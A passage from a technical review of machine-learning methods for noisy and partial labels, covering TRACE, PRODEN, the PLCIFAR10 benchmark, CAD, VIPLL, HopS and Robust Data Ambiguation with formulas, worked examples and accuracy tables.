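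Fan and Li ran a small check on Clothing1M, using the language model GPT-5.6's labels for 800 images as the reference. Among the images with high clean scores, the pseudo-target matched the seller's label on 93% and the reference on 80%. The reference labels may contain errors, so this is only rough support.

### One score for two questions

Fan and Li blame the formula that DivideMix, Robust LR and similar methods share. It gives the given label a weight of w and the prediction a weight of 1 − w, so lowering the weight on the label automatically raises the weight on the prediction. But the prediction comes from networks trained on the same faulty labels, so it can be wrong when the given label is also wrong.

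They support this with a ratio of correct to incorrect supervision. Suppose the given label is right with probability r and the pseudo-target with probability s. If the label already has some weight, giving more weight to the pseudo-target improves the ratio only if s is greater than r. A low r alone therefore doesn't justify trusting the pseudo-target.

By that standard, however, the shared formula is often right. Of the 10,466 CIFAR-100N images with low clean scores, only 473 (4.5%) had a correct label, while the pseudo-target was right on 57.8%. Shifting weight to the prediction was much better than keeping the label, although it still trained the network on many wrong targets. There is a stronger argument for ignoring images when neither the label nor the prediction is reliable.

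Fan and Li also looked inside the network for the source of the bad predictions. They studied ResNet-18, a standard network whose layers form four groups, and compared the gradients from noisy labels with those from the true ones. When symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 rose from 20% to 80%, the relative difference between the gradients grew from 1.57 to 2.05 in the first group and from 1.83 to 3.83 in the last.

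They then measured whether each mislabelled image lay closer to the centre of its labelled class than to that of its true class. With 50% noise, 29.0% of these images lay closer to their labelled class in the first group of layers, and 99.7% did in the last. The later layers had rearranged the images to fit the wrong labels, while the early layers had changed much less.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. In MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the share in the last group was only 20.9%. On CIFAR-10N Aggregate, which has mild human label noise, the gradient contrast between early and late layers almost disappeared in one network and slightly reversed in another. Fan and Li also replaced layers in a network trained on noisy labels with layers from one trained on clean labels, but accuracy fell by about 40 to 74 points whichever layers they replaced.

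This evidence also does not fully match the methods it is meant to explain. At the same 50% noise rate on CIFAR-10, Robust LR's pseudo-targets were correct for 96.4% of the wrongly labelled examples with low clean scores, so its networks had evidently not memorised the wrong labels as the diagnostic network had. The layer measurements show how memorised errors appear in a network, but not that the shared formula causes the memorisation.

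### Separate weights in TRACE

TRACE, Fan and Li's own method, scores the label and the pseudo-target separately. The label's score, a, starts from the loss-based clean probability. It also depends on how much an image's set of similar images changes between early and late layers, because a large change can be a sign of a wrong label. If the two networks predict different classes, the score falls further. The pseudo-target's score, c, is simply its highest class probability. The weights are:

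- given label: a
- pseudo-target: b = (1 − a) × c

The target is the weighted average of the two, and the sum a + b, with a minimum of 0.2, sets the image's weight in training. If a is 0.2 and the pseudo-target has a confidence of 0.6, the older formula would give the pseudo-target 80% of the weight in the average. In TRACE, b is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the pseudo-target gets 71%, and the image's weight in training is 0.68 before the method rescales the weights within each batch.

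If the confidence is 0.99, b is 0.79 and the result is almost the same as before. TRACE therefore reduces the influence of uncertain guesses but barely reduces that of confident mistakes. Fan and Li say that the confidence score does not guarantee correctness.

Adding TRACE to existing methods improved their results, which were averaged over three random seeds. Across ten artificial noise settings, the average gain was 0.82 points for DivideMix, 1.16 for Robust LR and, among newer methods, 0.62 for DISC and 0.70 for ANNE. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the average gains were between 0.50 and 0.58 points. On Clothing1M, TRACE raised DivideMix's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.6%.

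Most of TRACE's improvement over Robust LR came from judging the labels better, and only a small part came from the separate weight for the pseudo-target. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, Robust LR scored 74.71% and the full version of TRACE 76.22%. Changing only the pseudo-target's weight from 1 − a to (1 − a) × c raised accuracy by 0.24 points, from 75.86% to 76.10%. Two variants that both seem to use the improved label score with the old formula differed from each other by more than that, 0.43 points (75.43% and 75.86%).

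TRACE improved results only slightly on CIFAR-100N, raising DivideMix from 55.2% to 56.0% and Robust LR from 62.3% to 63.1%. With Robust LR, the share of correct pseudo-targets over the whole training set fell slightly, from 71.86% to 71.22%. A separate score for the correction cannot help when the label's own score is wrongly high, as it was for half of the mistakes in this dataset. Catching those mistakes would take evidence from outside the labels the two networks were trained on, such as a small trusted set or further answers from annotators.

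## Learning from candidate sets given by annotators: PRODEN and PLCIFAR10

Annotators can give more information about an ambiguous image if they may choose more than one label. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog can choose both, so the true label is more likely to be included. Partial-label learning trains a classifier on these candidate sets. Researchers usually assume that every set contains the true label, and they call identifying it disambiguation.

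Candidate sets also arise without any extra work from annotators. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several datasets of this kind. In some, the candidates for a face are the names in the caption or subtitles. In another, the candidates for a syllable of birdsong are all the species heard in the same ten-second recording.

### Averaging over the candidates

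Research on the problem goes back to Jin and Ghahramani's *Learning with Multiple Labels* (2002). *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes its method as a form of expectation-maximisation that repeatedly re-estimates a probability distribution over each example's candidate labels.

The simplest version never re-estimates anything and treats all candidates alike. For a set S with |S| labels, the loss is

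L = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(k), summed over the candidates k in S

With averaging, a photograph with the candidates cat and dog has a fixed target of one half for each. The classifier can still learn the right class. Across many similar photographs of cats, "cat" is in every candidate set while the other candidates vary, so "cat" gets the largest average target. But the true label's share shrinks as the sets grow. With seven candidates it is only 0.14, and Lv and colleagues warn that the false candidates may overwhelm it. However, averaging carries no risk of self-confirmation, because the model does not influence the targets.

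### When candidate sets contain enough information

If every photograph of a cat or a dog had the candidate labels "cat" and "dog", no algorithm could learn to tell the two apart from the candidate sets. The ambiguity degree, γ, measures how close a dataset comes to this. It is the highest probability, over all inputs and wrong labels, that a particular wrong label appears in the set alongside the true one.

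The small-ambiguity condition is that γ is less than 1. A wrong prediction then has a probability of at least 1 − γ of falling outside the candidate set, so it can be detected with enough data. With γ = 0.9, a single set may rule out a wrong prediction only one time in ten. But if a network makes the same mistake on a hundred similar images with independently drawn sets, the chance that every set includes the wrong label is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

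### The smallest-loss rule

Lv and colleagues reasoned that only the true label should affect training, and defined the loss on a set as the smallest loss on any of its candidates:

L = min over k in S of −log p(k)

This amounts to training on a hard pseudo-label, namely the candidate that the network rates most likely.

They proved that if γ is below 1 and the input completely determines the true label, the classifier with the lowest expected loss under this rule is the one that ordinary training on true labels would ideally find. A classifier that always gives the true label a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Another classifier could match it while getting some input wrong only if its wrong answer were in every set that the input could receive, which the small-ambiguity condition (γ below 1) rules out.

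The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this classifier. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the candidates cat and dog, and the network predicts cat 0.5, dog 0.4 and frog 0.1. The rule selects cat, so the gradient is −0.5 for the cat logit and +0.4 for the dog logit. Gradient descent raises the first and lowers the second, so the rule selects cat again. Lv and colleagues observe that if the rule selects a wrong label at the beginning, training keeps concentrating on it until the end.

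Other images may not be enough to correct the mistake. Suppose a hundred similar photographs all show cats, and the network must give them all the same prediction. Ninety have the candidates cat and dog, and ten have cat and frog. If the network starts by predicting dog with probability 0.9 and cat with probability 0.1, the rule selects dog for the ninety and cat for the ten. The average target is then dog 0.9 and cat 0.1, which equals the current prediction, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The average loss is 0.33, although predicting cat with certainty would bring it to zero.

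### PRODEN's weights

PRODEN, short for progressive identification, is Lv and colleagues' practical substitute for the smallest-loss rule. It gives each candidate a weight and trains on the loss −Σ w(k) log p(k). The weights start out equal, at 1/|S|. After that, they are the network's predictions, rescaled to add up to one within the set:

w(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j), summed over the candidates j in S

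Labels outside the set always have a weight of zero.

Suppose the network predicts cat 0.4, dog 0.2 and frog 0.4 for a photograph whose candidate labels are cat and dog. The candidates' total probability is 0.6, so the new weights are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 for cat and 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 for dog. The gradient for each logit is the prediction minus the weight, which is −0.27 for cat, −0.13 for dog and +0.4 for frog. Subtracting these values from the logits changes the prediction to cat 0.51, dog 0.22 and frog 0.26. The next weights are then 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog.

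A simpler loss has the same gradient. Let P be the total probability of the candidates. In terms of the logits,

−log P = −log Σ exp z(j) [candidates only] + log Σ exp z(j) [all classes]

The derivative of the second term with respect to z(k) is p(k). The derivative of the first is −p(k) / P for a candidate and zero for any other label, which is −w(k) in both cases. The sum is p(k) − w(k), which is PRODEN's gradient. PRODEN therefore maximises the total probability of the candidates if the weights come from the current prediction. In the published algorithm they come from the previous time the image was used, so the two gradients match only approximately.

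Once all the probability lies inside the candidate set, P is 1, the weights equal the predicted probabilities, and the gradient is zero. If the candidates are cat and dog, a prediction of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog is then as good as 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog. A single candidate set contains no evidence about which candidate is true, and PRODEN's loss doesn't add any.

Training does favour the leading candidate on the way to zero loss, though, because that candidate's logit increases more at each step. If the network were trained on the example photograph alone, in small steps, cat's share of the candidate probability would rise from 0.67 to about 0.89 by the time frog's probability had fallen to 0.01. This is a mild form of self-confirmation, and it weakens as the probability outside the candidate set approaches zero. Under the smallest-loss rule, it continues until one candidate has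 all the probability.

PRODEN also avoids the double counting that comes from applying Bayes' rule repeatedly to the same noisy label. A candidate set only rules labels out, so repeatedly rescaling probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 within the same set leaves them unchanged.

### How other examples choose between candidates

The information for choosing between candidates has to come from similar images with different sets. In the group of a hundred cat photographs, PRODEN corrects the wrong prediction that the smallest-loss rule could not. When the network gives dog a probability of 0.9 and cat 0.1, cat gets a weight of 0.1 in the ninety sets that contain both cat and dog, and a weight of 1 in the ten that contain cat and frog. The average is 0.19. If the network moves to that value, the next average is 0.27, and cat overtakes dog in the sixth round. The correction comes from the ten sets without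 dog, because the other ninety are compatible with either answer.

PRODEN can also handle some class overlap, which the theorem excludes by assuming that the input determines the label. Suppose a large group of blurred photographs look alike, and 80% show cats and the rest dogs. Annotators always tick the true animal and, half the time, the other one too. Then 40% of the sets contain only cat, 10% only dog and 50% both. The smallest-loss rule assigns all the mixed sets to cat and settles on a probability of 0.9 for cat. PRODEN's loss depends only on the sets with one label, 80% of which are cat, so it settles on the correct 0.8.

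This works because the annotators are as likely to add the second label when the animal is a cat as when it is a dog, so PRODEN's weights are the class posterior given the image and the set. If annotators instead ticked both animals for every blurred photograph, the sets would contain no information about the proportions of cats and dogs.

### PRODEN's experiments and PiCO

Lv and colleagues created candidate sets for CIFAR-10, MNIST and two datasets similar to MNIST, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. They added each wrong label with a probability of 0.1 or 0.7, which gives roughly two or seven candidates per image. At 0.1, with every type of model, PRODEN was about as accurate as training on the true labels. At 0.7, this was still true on MNIST and the clothing images.

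They also tested variants of the method. Keeping the weights equal throughout was less accurate, and so was giving all the weight to the leading candidate. A third variant updated the weights only every 100 epochs and did much worse in complex networks. Lv and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since a network trained long enough on equal weights learns to reproduce them, and its outputs then provide little information for the next update. When wrong labels were added at a rate of 0.7 to Synthetic Control, a small dataset with six classes, the infrequent updates reduced accuracy from 95.00% to 48.33% even in a linear model.

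PiCO, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares images more directly. It keeps a prototype for each class. The prototype is a running average of the internal features of images that the network assigns to that class. Each image's target gradually moves towards the candidate whose prototype is most similar to the image. PiCO also uses contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images with the same predicted class together and pushes the others apart. Because the network's predictions determine which images shape a prototype, a consistent mistake can distort the prototype too.

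### Human candidate sets in PLCIFAR10

Most image experiments in this field used artificial candidate sets until Wang and colleagues released PLCIFAR10 in February 2025. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images into 5,000 tasks of ten images and asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete each task. Workers could tick up to six labels per image and earned one cent per task.

The result was 502,190 candidate sets containing 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 labels per set, so workers usually ticked just one. Wang and colleagues combined the sets in two ways:

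| Version | Set given to each image | Average number of candidates | Sets without the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCIFAR10-Aggregate | Every label that any of the ten workers ticked | 4.87 | 0.13% |
| PLCIFAR10-Vaguest | The largest set from a single worker | 3.49 | 17.56% |

The Aggregate sets almost always contain the true label, but they cover nearly half the classes. They also discard the counts, so a label that nine workers ticked looks the same as one that a single worker ticked by mistake. An algorithm that used the counts would have much more information.

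The Vaguest sets omit the true label about as often as the single answers in CIFAR-10N are wrong (17% to 18%), although a longer list might be expected to include it more often. Perhaps the workers who ticked the most labels were the least careful, but Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the two datasets come from different groups of workers.

Wrong labels also entered the human sets at very different rates depending on the class. Many algorithms assume equal rates, and some of them failed badly. One of them, EXP, scored 10.00% on Aggregate, the level of random guessing.

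### Choosing settings without true labels

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop. Wang and colleagues point out that most papers on partial-label learning choose these settings using a validation set with true labels, which are by definition unavailable in this problem. In a pilot experiment, adding those labelled images to the training data improved many algorithms more than using them to tune settings did.

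Their benchmark, PLENCH, therefore sets aside some images with candidate sets for validation and offers two criteria that need no true labels. The covering rate is the share of these images for which the predicted class is in the candidate set. If every wrong label enters a set with the same probability c, the expected covering rate is

covering rate = accuracy + c × (1 − accuracy)

With c = 0.5, an accuracy of 80% gives a covering rate of 90%. The covering rate overestimates accuracy but still ranks classifiers in the right order. With human candidate sets, the ranking can be wrong. If a network mistakes dogs for cats and annotators often tick "cat" for dogs too, many of the network's mistakes will count as covered.

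The second criterion, approximated accuracy, gives partial credit. A prediction scores the predicted class's PRODEN weight if that class is in the candidate set, and zero otherwise. For example, if the network predicts cat 0.6, dog 0.2 and frog 0.2, and the candidates are cat and dog, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues proved that this estimates accuracy correctly if the network's probabilities are right and if, for a given image, the candidate set would have been equally likely whichever candidate were the true label. But a network can raise its score by becoming overconfident, so self-confirmation can affect the choice of settings as well as the training.

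In practice, the covering rate was better than approximated accuracy for choosing settings. On the Vaguest sets, PRODEN reached 74.95% test accuracy with settings chosen by covering rate and 68.54% with those chosen by approximated accuracy. When true labels were used to choose, it reached 74.78% if the choice was limited to the final version of each network, and 76.94% if earlier versions were allowed. Good settings therefore improved accuracy by as much as many of the differences between algorithms.

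### Comparing 27 algorithms

PLENCH covers 27 algorithms and 11 datasets. Eight of the algorithms come from a related problem in which annotators name classes an image does not belong to. Wang and colleagues ran 26 of the 27 on PLCIFAR10 and left out the other because it needed too much computation. They used three random splits of the data and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each.

The table shows test accuracy for PRODEN, PiCO and six other methods, with settings chosen by covering rate. DenseNet and ResNet are standard image networks. ABLE adds contrastive learning, and DIRK combines contrastive learning with a teacher network whose predictions guide the main network. ABS-GCE averages over the candidates with a loss that tolerates errors better than cross-entropy. FREDIS, ALIM and PiCO+ are meant for candidate sets that may lack the true label.

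| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 85.95% | 74.95% | 80.94% | 72.73% |
| PiCO | 79.20% | 74.06% | 74.89% | 71.76% |
| ABLE | 85.86% | 75.49% | 81.38% | 71.68% |
| DIRK | 85.90% | 80.32% | 77.74% | 70.47% |
| ABS-GCE | 74.21% | 75.17% | 72.48% | 73.30% |
| FREDIS | 85.01% | 74.57% | 81.25% | 71.38% |
| ALIM | 63.51% | 65.49% | 56.61% | 61.91% |
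| PiCO+ | 60.07% | 61.59% | 57.05% | 62.45% |

PRODEN, one of the oldest and simplest deep-learning methods in the comparison, was at or near the top on the Aggregate sets with both ResNet and DenseNet. It also did well on most of the nine non-image datasets. Wang and colleagues concluded that many simple algorithms match or beat complicated ones, and that no algorithm is best in every setting. For example, DIRK led by about four points on the Vaguest sets with ResNet but fell behind PRODEN with DenseNet.

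Wang and colleagues compared two earlier papers that had tested the same algorithms on the same two datasets with the same networks, and found that the algorithms' rankings differed greatly between the papers. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 may therefore come from differences in experimental set-up.

### Sets that omit the true label

PRODEN with ResNet scored 11 points lower on the Vaguest sets than on the Aggregate sets, even though the Vaguest sets are smaller. Missing true labels are the likely cause. Suppose a photograph shows a deer but its candidates are cat and dog, and the network correctly predicts deer with a probability of 0.9. Deer has a weight of zero because it is outside the set, so its gradient is +0.9 and training strongly lowers the probability of the correct label. A candidate set protects against self-confirmation by limiting what the network can choose, but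 the same limit prevents PRODEN from correcting a set that lacks the true label.

Methods designed for this problem relax the limit. FREDIS adds labels to the candidate sets as well as removing them. ALIM's training target includes some of the network's confidence in labels outside the set. PiCO+ uses distances between images to select examples whose sets look reliable.

None of them solved the problem on the Vaguest sets. FREDIS did about as well as PRODEN. ALIM and PiCO+ were roughly 9 to 13 points worse, even though Wang and colleagues gave both methods the true share of bad sets. With DenseNet, ABS-GCE was the best of all 26 methods, and it does no disambiguation. Not committing to any candidate may help when some sets lack the true label.

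### Candidates that depend on the image

Even when every candidate set contains the true label, learning is difficult if the wrong candidates are classes that the image resembles. Researchers usually simulate this by training a network on the true labels, then adding to each image's set the wrong classes to which the network assigns a relatively high probability. *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CIFAR-10 sets of this kind, 96.62% of the cats and dogs had both "cat" and "dog" as candidates, so only about one in thirty of these images helps to tell the two classes apart.

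Self-confirmation is a particular danger with candidate sets from annotators. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reduction-Based Pseudo-Label Generation for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, argue that the network overfits wrong candidates that fit the image's features, then produces worse targets from what it has learned. They add an auxiliary network with one branch for each class, trained with that class removed from the candidate sets. If a cat's candidates are "cat" and "dog", the branch trained without "dog" gives better targets because it can't choose "dog", but the same branch is always wrong when the image does show a dog.

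The method therefore has to weight the branches differently for each image, and it learns how to do this from a validation set with true labels. With the learned weights, it scored 87.53% on CIFAR-10 and 65.03% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.04% and 62.56% for PRODEN. With equal weights, it scored 85.43% and 61.18%, below PRODEN on both. The advantage on these datasets came from the true labels, which PRODEN used only to choose its settings.

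Zhao and colleagues' own method, CAD, needs no true labels for training. For each candidate label, it makes a version of the image that emphasises features of that class, so a photograph with the candidates cat and dog gets a more cat-like and a more dog-like version. Contrastive learning then groups the cat-like versions of different images together and keeps them apart from the dog-like ones. CAD also penalises high confidence in labels outside the candidate set, most heavily where the network is most confident. The main method uses an image-editing model to make the new images, while a variant, CAD-CAM, dims the parts of the original that matter least for the class.

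| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 83.18% | 67.77% | 52.77% |
| PiCO | 82.91% | 58.56% | 62.64% |
| ABLE | 83.92% | 63.92% | 54.19% |
| DIRK | 90.87% | 68.77% | 64.95% |
| CAD-CAM | 92.69% | 69.08% | 74.56% |
| CAD | 93.57% | 72.03% | 69.46% |

The editing model brings in outside knowledge of what the classes look like, but CAD-CAM beats the older methods without it. The editing model helped less with pet breeds, probably because it lacked information about how similar breeds differ. Adding a written description of each breed to the editing model's instructions raised CAD's accuracy from 69.46% to 76.23%.

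In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left each image's most confusing class out of its CIFAR-10 candidate set. CAD then scored 95.60%, DIRK 95.65% and ABLE 95.31%. ABLE gained more than 11 points, and the differences between the three methods almost disappeared. Most of the difficulty on this benchmark evidently comes from one persistent wrong candidate per image.

Some of these images are hard to classify even after training on true labels. Zhao and colleagues examined DIRK's mistakes on images that closely resembled an image from another class, where both classes were candidates for both images. A network trained on the true labels classified 79.43% of these images correctly on CIFAR-100 but only 27.45% on CIFAR-10. CAD's advantage was also much smaller on human candidate sets. In their test on PLCIFAR10, CAD scored 93.24% and DIRK scored 92.91%.

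### Evidence from outside the classifier

Two other recent methods are meant to use evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier's own predictions. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (Fuchs and Klein, 2025) introduces VIPLL, which estimates the probability of each label given both the input and its candidate set. It trains a second model to reconstruct the input's features from a proposed label and a short code. A label is more plausible if it helps to reconstruct the features, as "bird" would for an image that shows wings. VIPLL first trains this model with equal weights on the candidate labels, before the classifier has made any predictions that could mislead it.

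VIPLL had higher average accuracy than all nine other methods on seven of ten datasets. On MNIST, it scored 80.81% and PRODEN scored 71.10%. A version of VIPLL without the reconstruction model reached only 52.93%. PRODEN had the highest accuracy on one dataset of web images and was within one percentage point of VIPLL on CIFAR-100 and the Japanese character dataset.

VIPLL assumes that the true label is always in the candidate set and that, once the class is known, the set doesn't depend on the image. The second assumption was false for the five datasets with artificial candidates, because Fuchs and Klein made the wrong labels depend partly on the image. VIPLL still did well on most of these datasets.

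*Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces HopS, a method that uses similar images to help choose among an image's candidate labels. HopS relies on CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, and keeps CLIP's image features fixed during training. For each image, it finds the most similar training images, counts how often each label appears in their candidate sets and drops any of the image's own candidates that rarely appear there. It then selects the remaining candidate with the highest predicted probability.

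If an image has the candidates cat and dog, and nearly all its neighbours' candidate sets contain cat but few contain dog, HopS drops dog. PRODEN uses the same kind of evidence indirectly, through the network's shared weights. HopS's features are fixed, so choosing a wrong label can't change which images count as neighbours, whereas in PiCO it could.

HopS also selects labels a second time, for the whole batch at once, so that each class's share of the images is in line with how often it appears among the candidates. This works much like the class-prior term in joint optimisation. HopS outperformed the methods it was compared with on eight datasets, including some with candidates chosen for their similarity to the true class. Counting neighbours' labels helps less with such candidates, because the neighbours of a cat image may all have "dog" in their sets too.

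These methods need candidate sets, but most datasets have only one label per example. *PaSta* (2026) describes a newer line of work that builds the sets from noisy single labels. The model's predictions then help determine which labels are candidates, so its mistakes can affect the set itself.

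## Adding candidate labels when the model doubts the given one: Robust Data Ambiguation

Robust Data Ambiguation (RDA), which Lienen and Hüllermeier introduced in 2023, builds a candidate set from a single noisy label and the network's own prediction. The set always includes the given label, and it includes any other class while the network's predicted probability for that class is high enough. Lienen and Hüllermeier argue that replacing a suspect label outright is hasty early in training, when predictions are poor. Keeping both labels makes the set more likely to contain the true one.

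### From one target to a set of targets

RDA extends label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* (2021). Label smoothing, an older technique, takes a fixed share of the target's probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. With three classes and a share of 0.1, the target is 0.93 for the given label and 0.03 for each of the others. Training then penalises a prediction of 0.99 for being too confident, even on a clear photograph.

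Label relaxation instead accepts every distribution that gives the other classes a total probability of at most α. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set. With α = 0.1, any prediction that gives the given label a probability of at least 0.9 has zero loss, however the remaining probability is divided.

Label relaxation improved calibration. On CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for label smoothing, which had almost the same accuracy. Temperature scaling, which rescales the logits using held-out data, left a gap of 4.1%.

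RDA defines its credal sets with a possibility distribution, π, which gives each class an upper limit on its probability. The limit for a group of classes is the largest limit of any member. If A has a possibility of 1 and B and C have 0.1 each, B and C may therefore have 0.1 between them. The rule is

π(k) = 1 if k is the given label or p(k) ≥ β, and π(k) = α otherwise

Here β is a confidence threshold, unlike the β in bootstrapping. With no added class, the rule reduces to label relaxation.

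### The optimistic loss

The loss is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any accepted distribution and the prediction. Hüllermeier introduced this optimistic loss in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) to fit a model and disambiguate its data at the same time. For example, if measurements are known only as intervals, one can fit a straight line while choosing a point in each interval. The points that allow the best fit are then the most plausible.

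That argument depends on the model's assumptions being correct, as Hüllermeier acknowledges. When the model is a straight line, a good fit is evidence for the chosen points, because a line cannot pass through arbitrary points. The evidence is much weaker for a deep network, which can fit arbitrary labels, so RDA has to rely on early learning instead.

Let P be the total predicted probability of the classes with possibility 1. If P is at least 1 − α, the loss is zero. Otherwise, the nearest accepted distribution gives those classes 1 − α in total and the others α, and keeps the prediction's proportions within each group. The loss simplifies to

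L = (1 − α) log [(1 − α) / P] + α log [α / (1 − P)]

Suppose the given label is A, the network gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1, and α is 0.1. With A as the only candidate, P is 0.2 and the loss is 0.9 log 4.5 + 0.1 log 0.125, or about 1.15. The nearest accepted distribution gives A 0.9, B 0.0875 and C 0.0125. Subtracting it from the prediction gives a gradient of −0.70 for A, +0.61 for B and +0.09 for C, so training pushes the prediction strongly towards the given label.

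If β is 0.6, B joins the set, P rises to 0.9, and the loss and gradient become zero. The label no longer influences the network, but the network doesn't learn B from this image either. A hard pseudo-label for B would have given a gradient of −0.3 on the B logit and made the network more certain of B. In RDA, further evidence for A or B has to come from other images.

This neutrality depends on the choice of divergence. Under cross-entropy, the accepted distribution with the smallest loss would put all its probability on B, which is again the smallest-loss rule for candidate sets. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularization Approach for Instance-based Superset Label Learning*, criticise an earlier optimistic loss for not separating the true label from the other candidates. (Superset learning is another name for partial-label learning.) RDA deliberately does not separate the candidates.

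RDA is also not completely neutral between the candidate labels. In their experiments, Lienen and Hüllermeier set α to 0.05, so a prediction of 0.1 for C still incurs a small loss. Training then raises each candidate's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the prediction is A 0.05, B 0.7 and C 0.25, the gradient is −0.013 for A's logit and −0.187 for B's. The push towards B is fourteen times as strong, so in this case RDA comes close to relabelling the image as B.

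### The threshold

The threshold falls during training, on the assumption that the network's predictions become more reliable:

β(T) = β₁ + ½ (β₀ − β₁) [1 + cos (πT / T_max)]

Here T is the current epoch, T_max is the last one, and π is the usual mathematical constant. For most datasets, the threshold starts at β₀ = 0.75 and ends at β₁ = 0.6. It is about 0.73 after a quarter of training and 0.675 halfway through. For CIFAR-100, Lienen and Hüllermeier kept it at 0.5. They chose these values by cross-validation on the noisy training data, so the method needs no trusted labels.

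With a threshold above one half, at most one class can join the given label. The threshold also determines which labels the network can memorise. Late in training, a photograph labelled dog has no effect if the network gives cat a probability of 0.7. If it gives cat only 0.55, the label has nearly its full effect, and a network that can fit the photograph individually may memorise the label.

Like joint optimisation, RDA has a degenerate solution. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.96 for every image, "cat" would be added to every candidate set. The other classes would share the remaining 0.04, which is within α, so the loss would be zero on the whole dataset. RDA has no class-prior term to prevent this, but its high initial threshold lets the network learn from the given labels first.

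Published tests of the threshold fit this account. With half the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, accuracy was 85.98% when the threshold ended at 0.5, 66.11% when it ended at 0.4, and 11.79%, close to guessing, when it ended at 0.2. Lienen and Hüllermeier do not report what the failed network predicted, so collapse onto one or a few classes is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Starting too low also lowered accuracy. With a final threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 81.71% when the threshold started at 0.75 and 65.71% when it started at 0.5. The same schedule, from 0.75 to 0.5, scored 85.98% in one test and 81.71% in the other, so only the large differences are informative.

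### Learning curves and accuracy

Lienen and Hüllermeier tracked the candidate sets on CIFAR-10 at the 50% noise rate. The sets for mislabelled images grew, while those for correctly labelled images barely changed. The share of sets that contained the true class rose for almost all of training, and the network classified more and more of the mislabelled images correctly.

Towards the end of training, the sets shrank while this share kept rising, so they were mostly losing wrong candidates. Lienen and Hüllermeier describe this as self-correction after wrong additions midway through. RDA can correct itself because it rebuilds each set from the current prediction, dropping an added class when its probability falls below the threshold. The set then contains only the given label, so the recovery is complete only if that label is right.

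The table gives test accuracies, which are averaged over five runs for artificial noise. For symmetric noise, the percentage is the share of labels replaced at random. Label relaxation uses α = 0.1.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Label relaxation | RDA | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 25% | 79.05% | 80.53% | 91.48% | 92.58% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 55.03% | 57.55% | 86.47% | 89.21% |
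| CIFAR-10, symmetric 75% | 30.03% | 29.83% | 48.11% | 76.16% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 77.90% | 77.83% | 85.95% | 84.61% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.16% | 36.77% | 59.83% | 64.28% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 62.83% | 62.46% | 69.62% | 64.27% |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 88.74% | 88.41% | 91.71% | 90.54% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 64.93% | 66.62% | 82.91% | 80.65% |
| CIFAR-100N | 52.88% | 52.01% | 59.22% | 59.32% |

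Label relaxation by itself did little against label noise, so nearly all of RDA's gain comes from the added candidates. RDA trailed SOP on symmetric noise but beat it on asymmetric noise and on the human labels of CIFAR-10N. Unlike SOP and early-learning regularisation, RDA doesn't store anything for each image. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, RDA scored 94.09% and ordinary training 94.12%, so the method barely reduces accuracy when the labels are good.

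The gains on web data were smaller. On WebVision, a collection of images found by web search, RDA scored 70.23%, compared with 66.96% for ordinary training and 69.4% for the best competing loss. On Clothing1M, RDA scored 71.42%, compared with 68.04% for ordinary training and 72.23% for joint optimisation. Lienen and Hüllermeier took the competitors' figures from earlier papers.

When Lienen and Hüllermeier instead ignored every image for which another class passed the threshold, accuracy on CIFAR-10N Worst fell from 82.91% to 76.57%. A set of two labels still trains the network to reject the other eight classes, which is useful if one of the two is right. Some of the difference may also come from RDA's push towards the leading candidate, an effect this test does not isolate.

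At the 75% noise rate, the average was 48.11%, with a standard deviation of 15.41 points between runs. Four runs near 55% and one near 21% would produce both figures. In a separate test with three runs of the same schedule, the average was 56.83% with a standard deviation of 1.71 points, so the method seems to work moderately well in most runs and fail badly in a few.

Keeping some labels fixed raised accuracy at the 75% noise rate to 67.08%, with a deviation of 2.09. Lienen and Hüllermeier trained a network normally for three epochs, then allowed no additions to the labels of the 10% of images with the smallest loss. Fixed labels from several classes rule out the degenerate solution, because always predicting "cat" would incur a high loss on every image with a different fixed label.

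### How a confident mistake survives

RDA chooses the candidates from the network's predictions, and its loss then accepts whichever candidate the network prefers. Both steps can protect a mistake.

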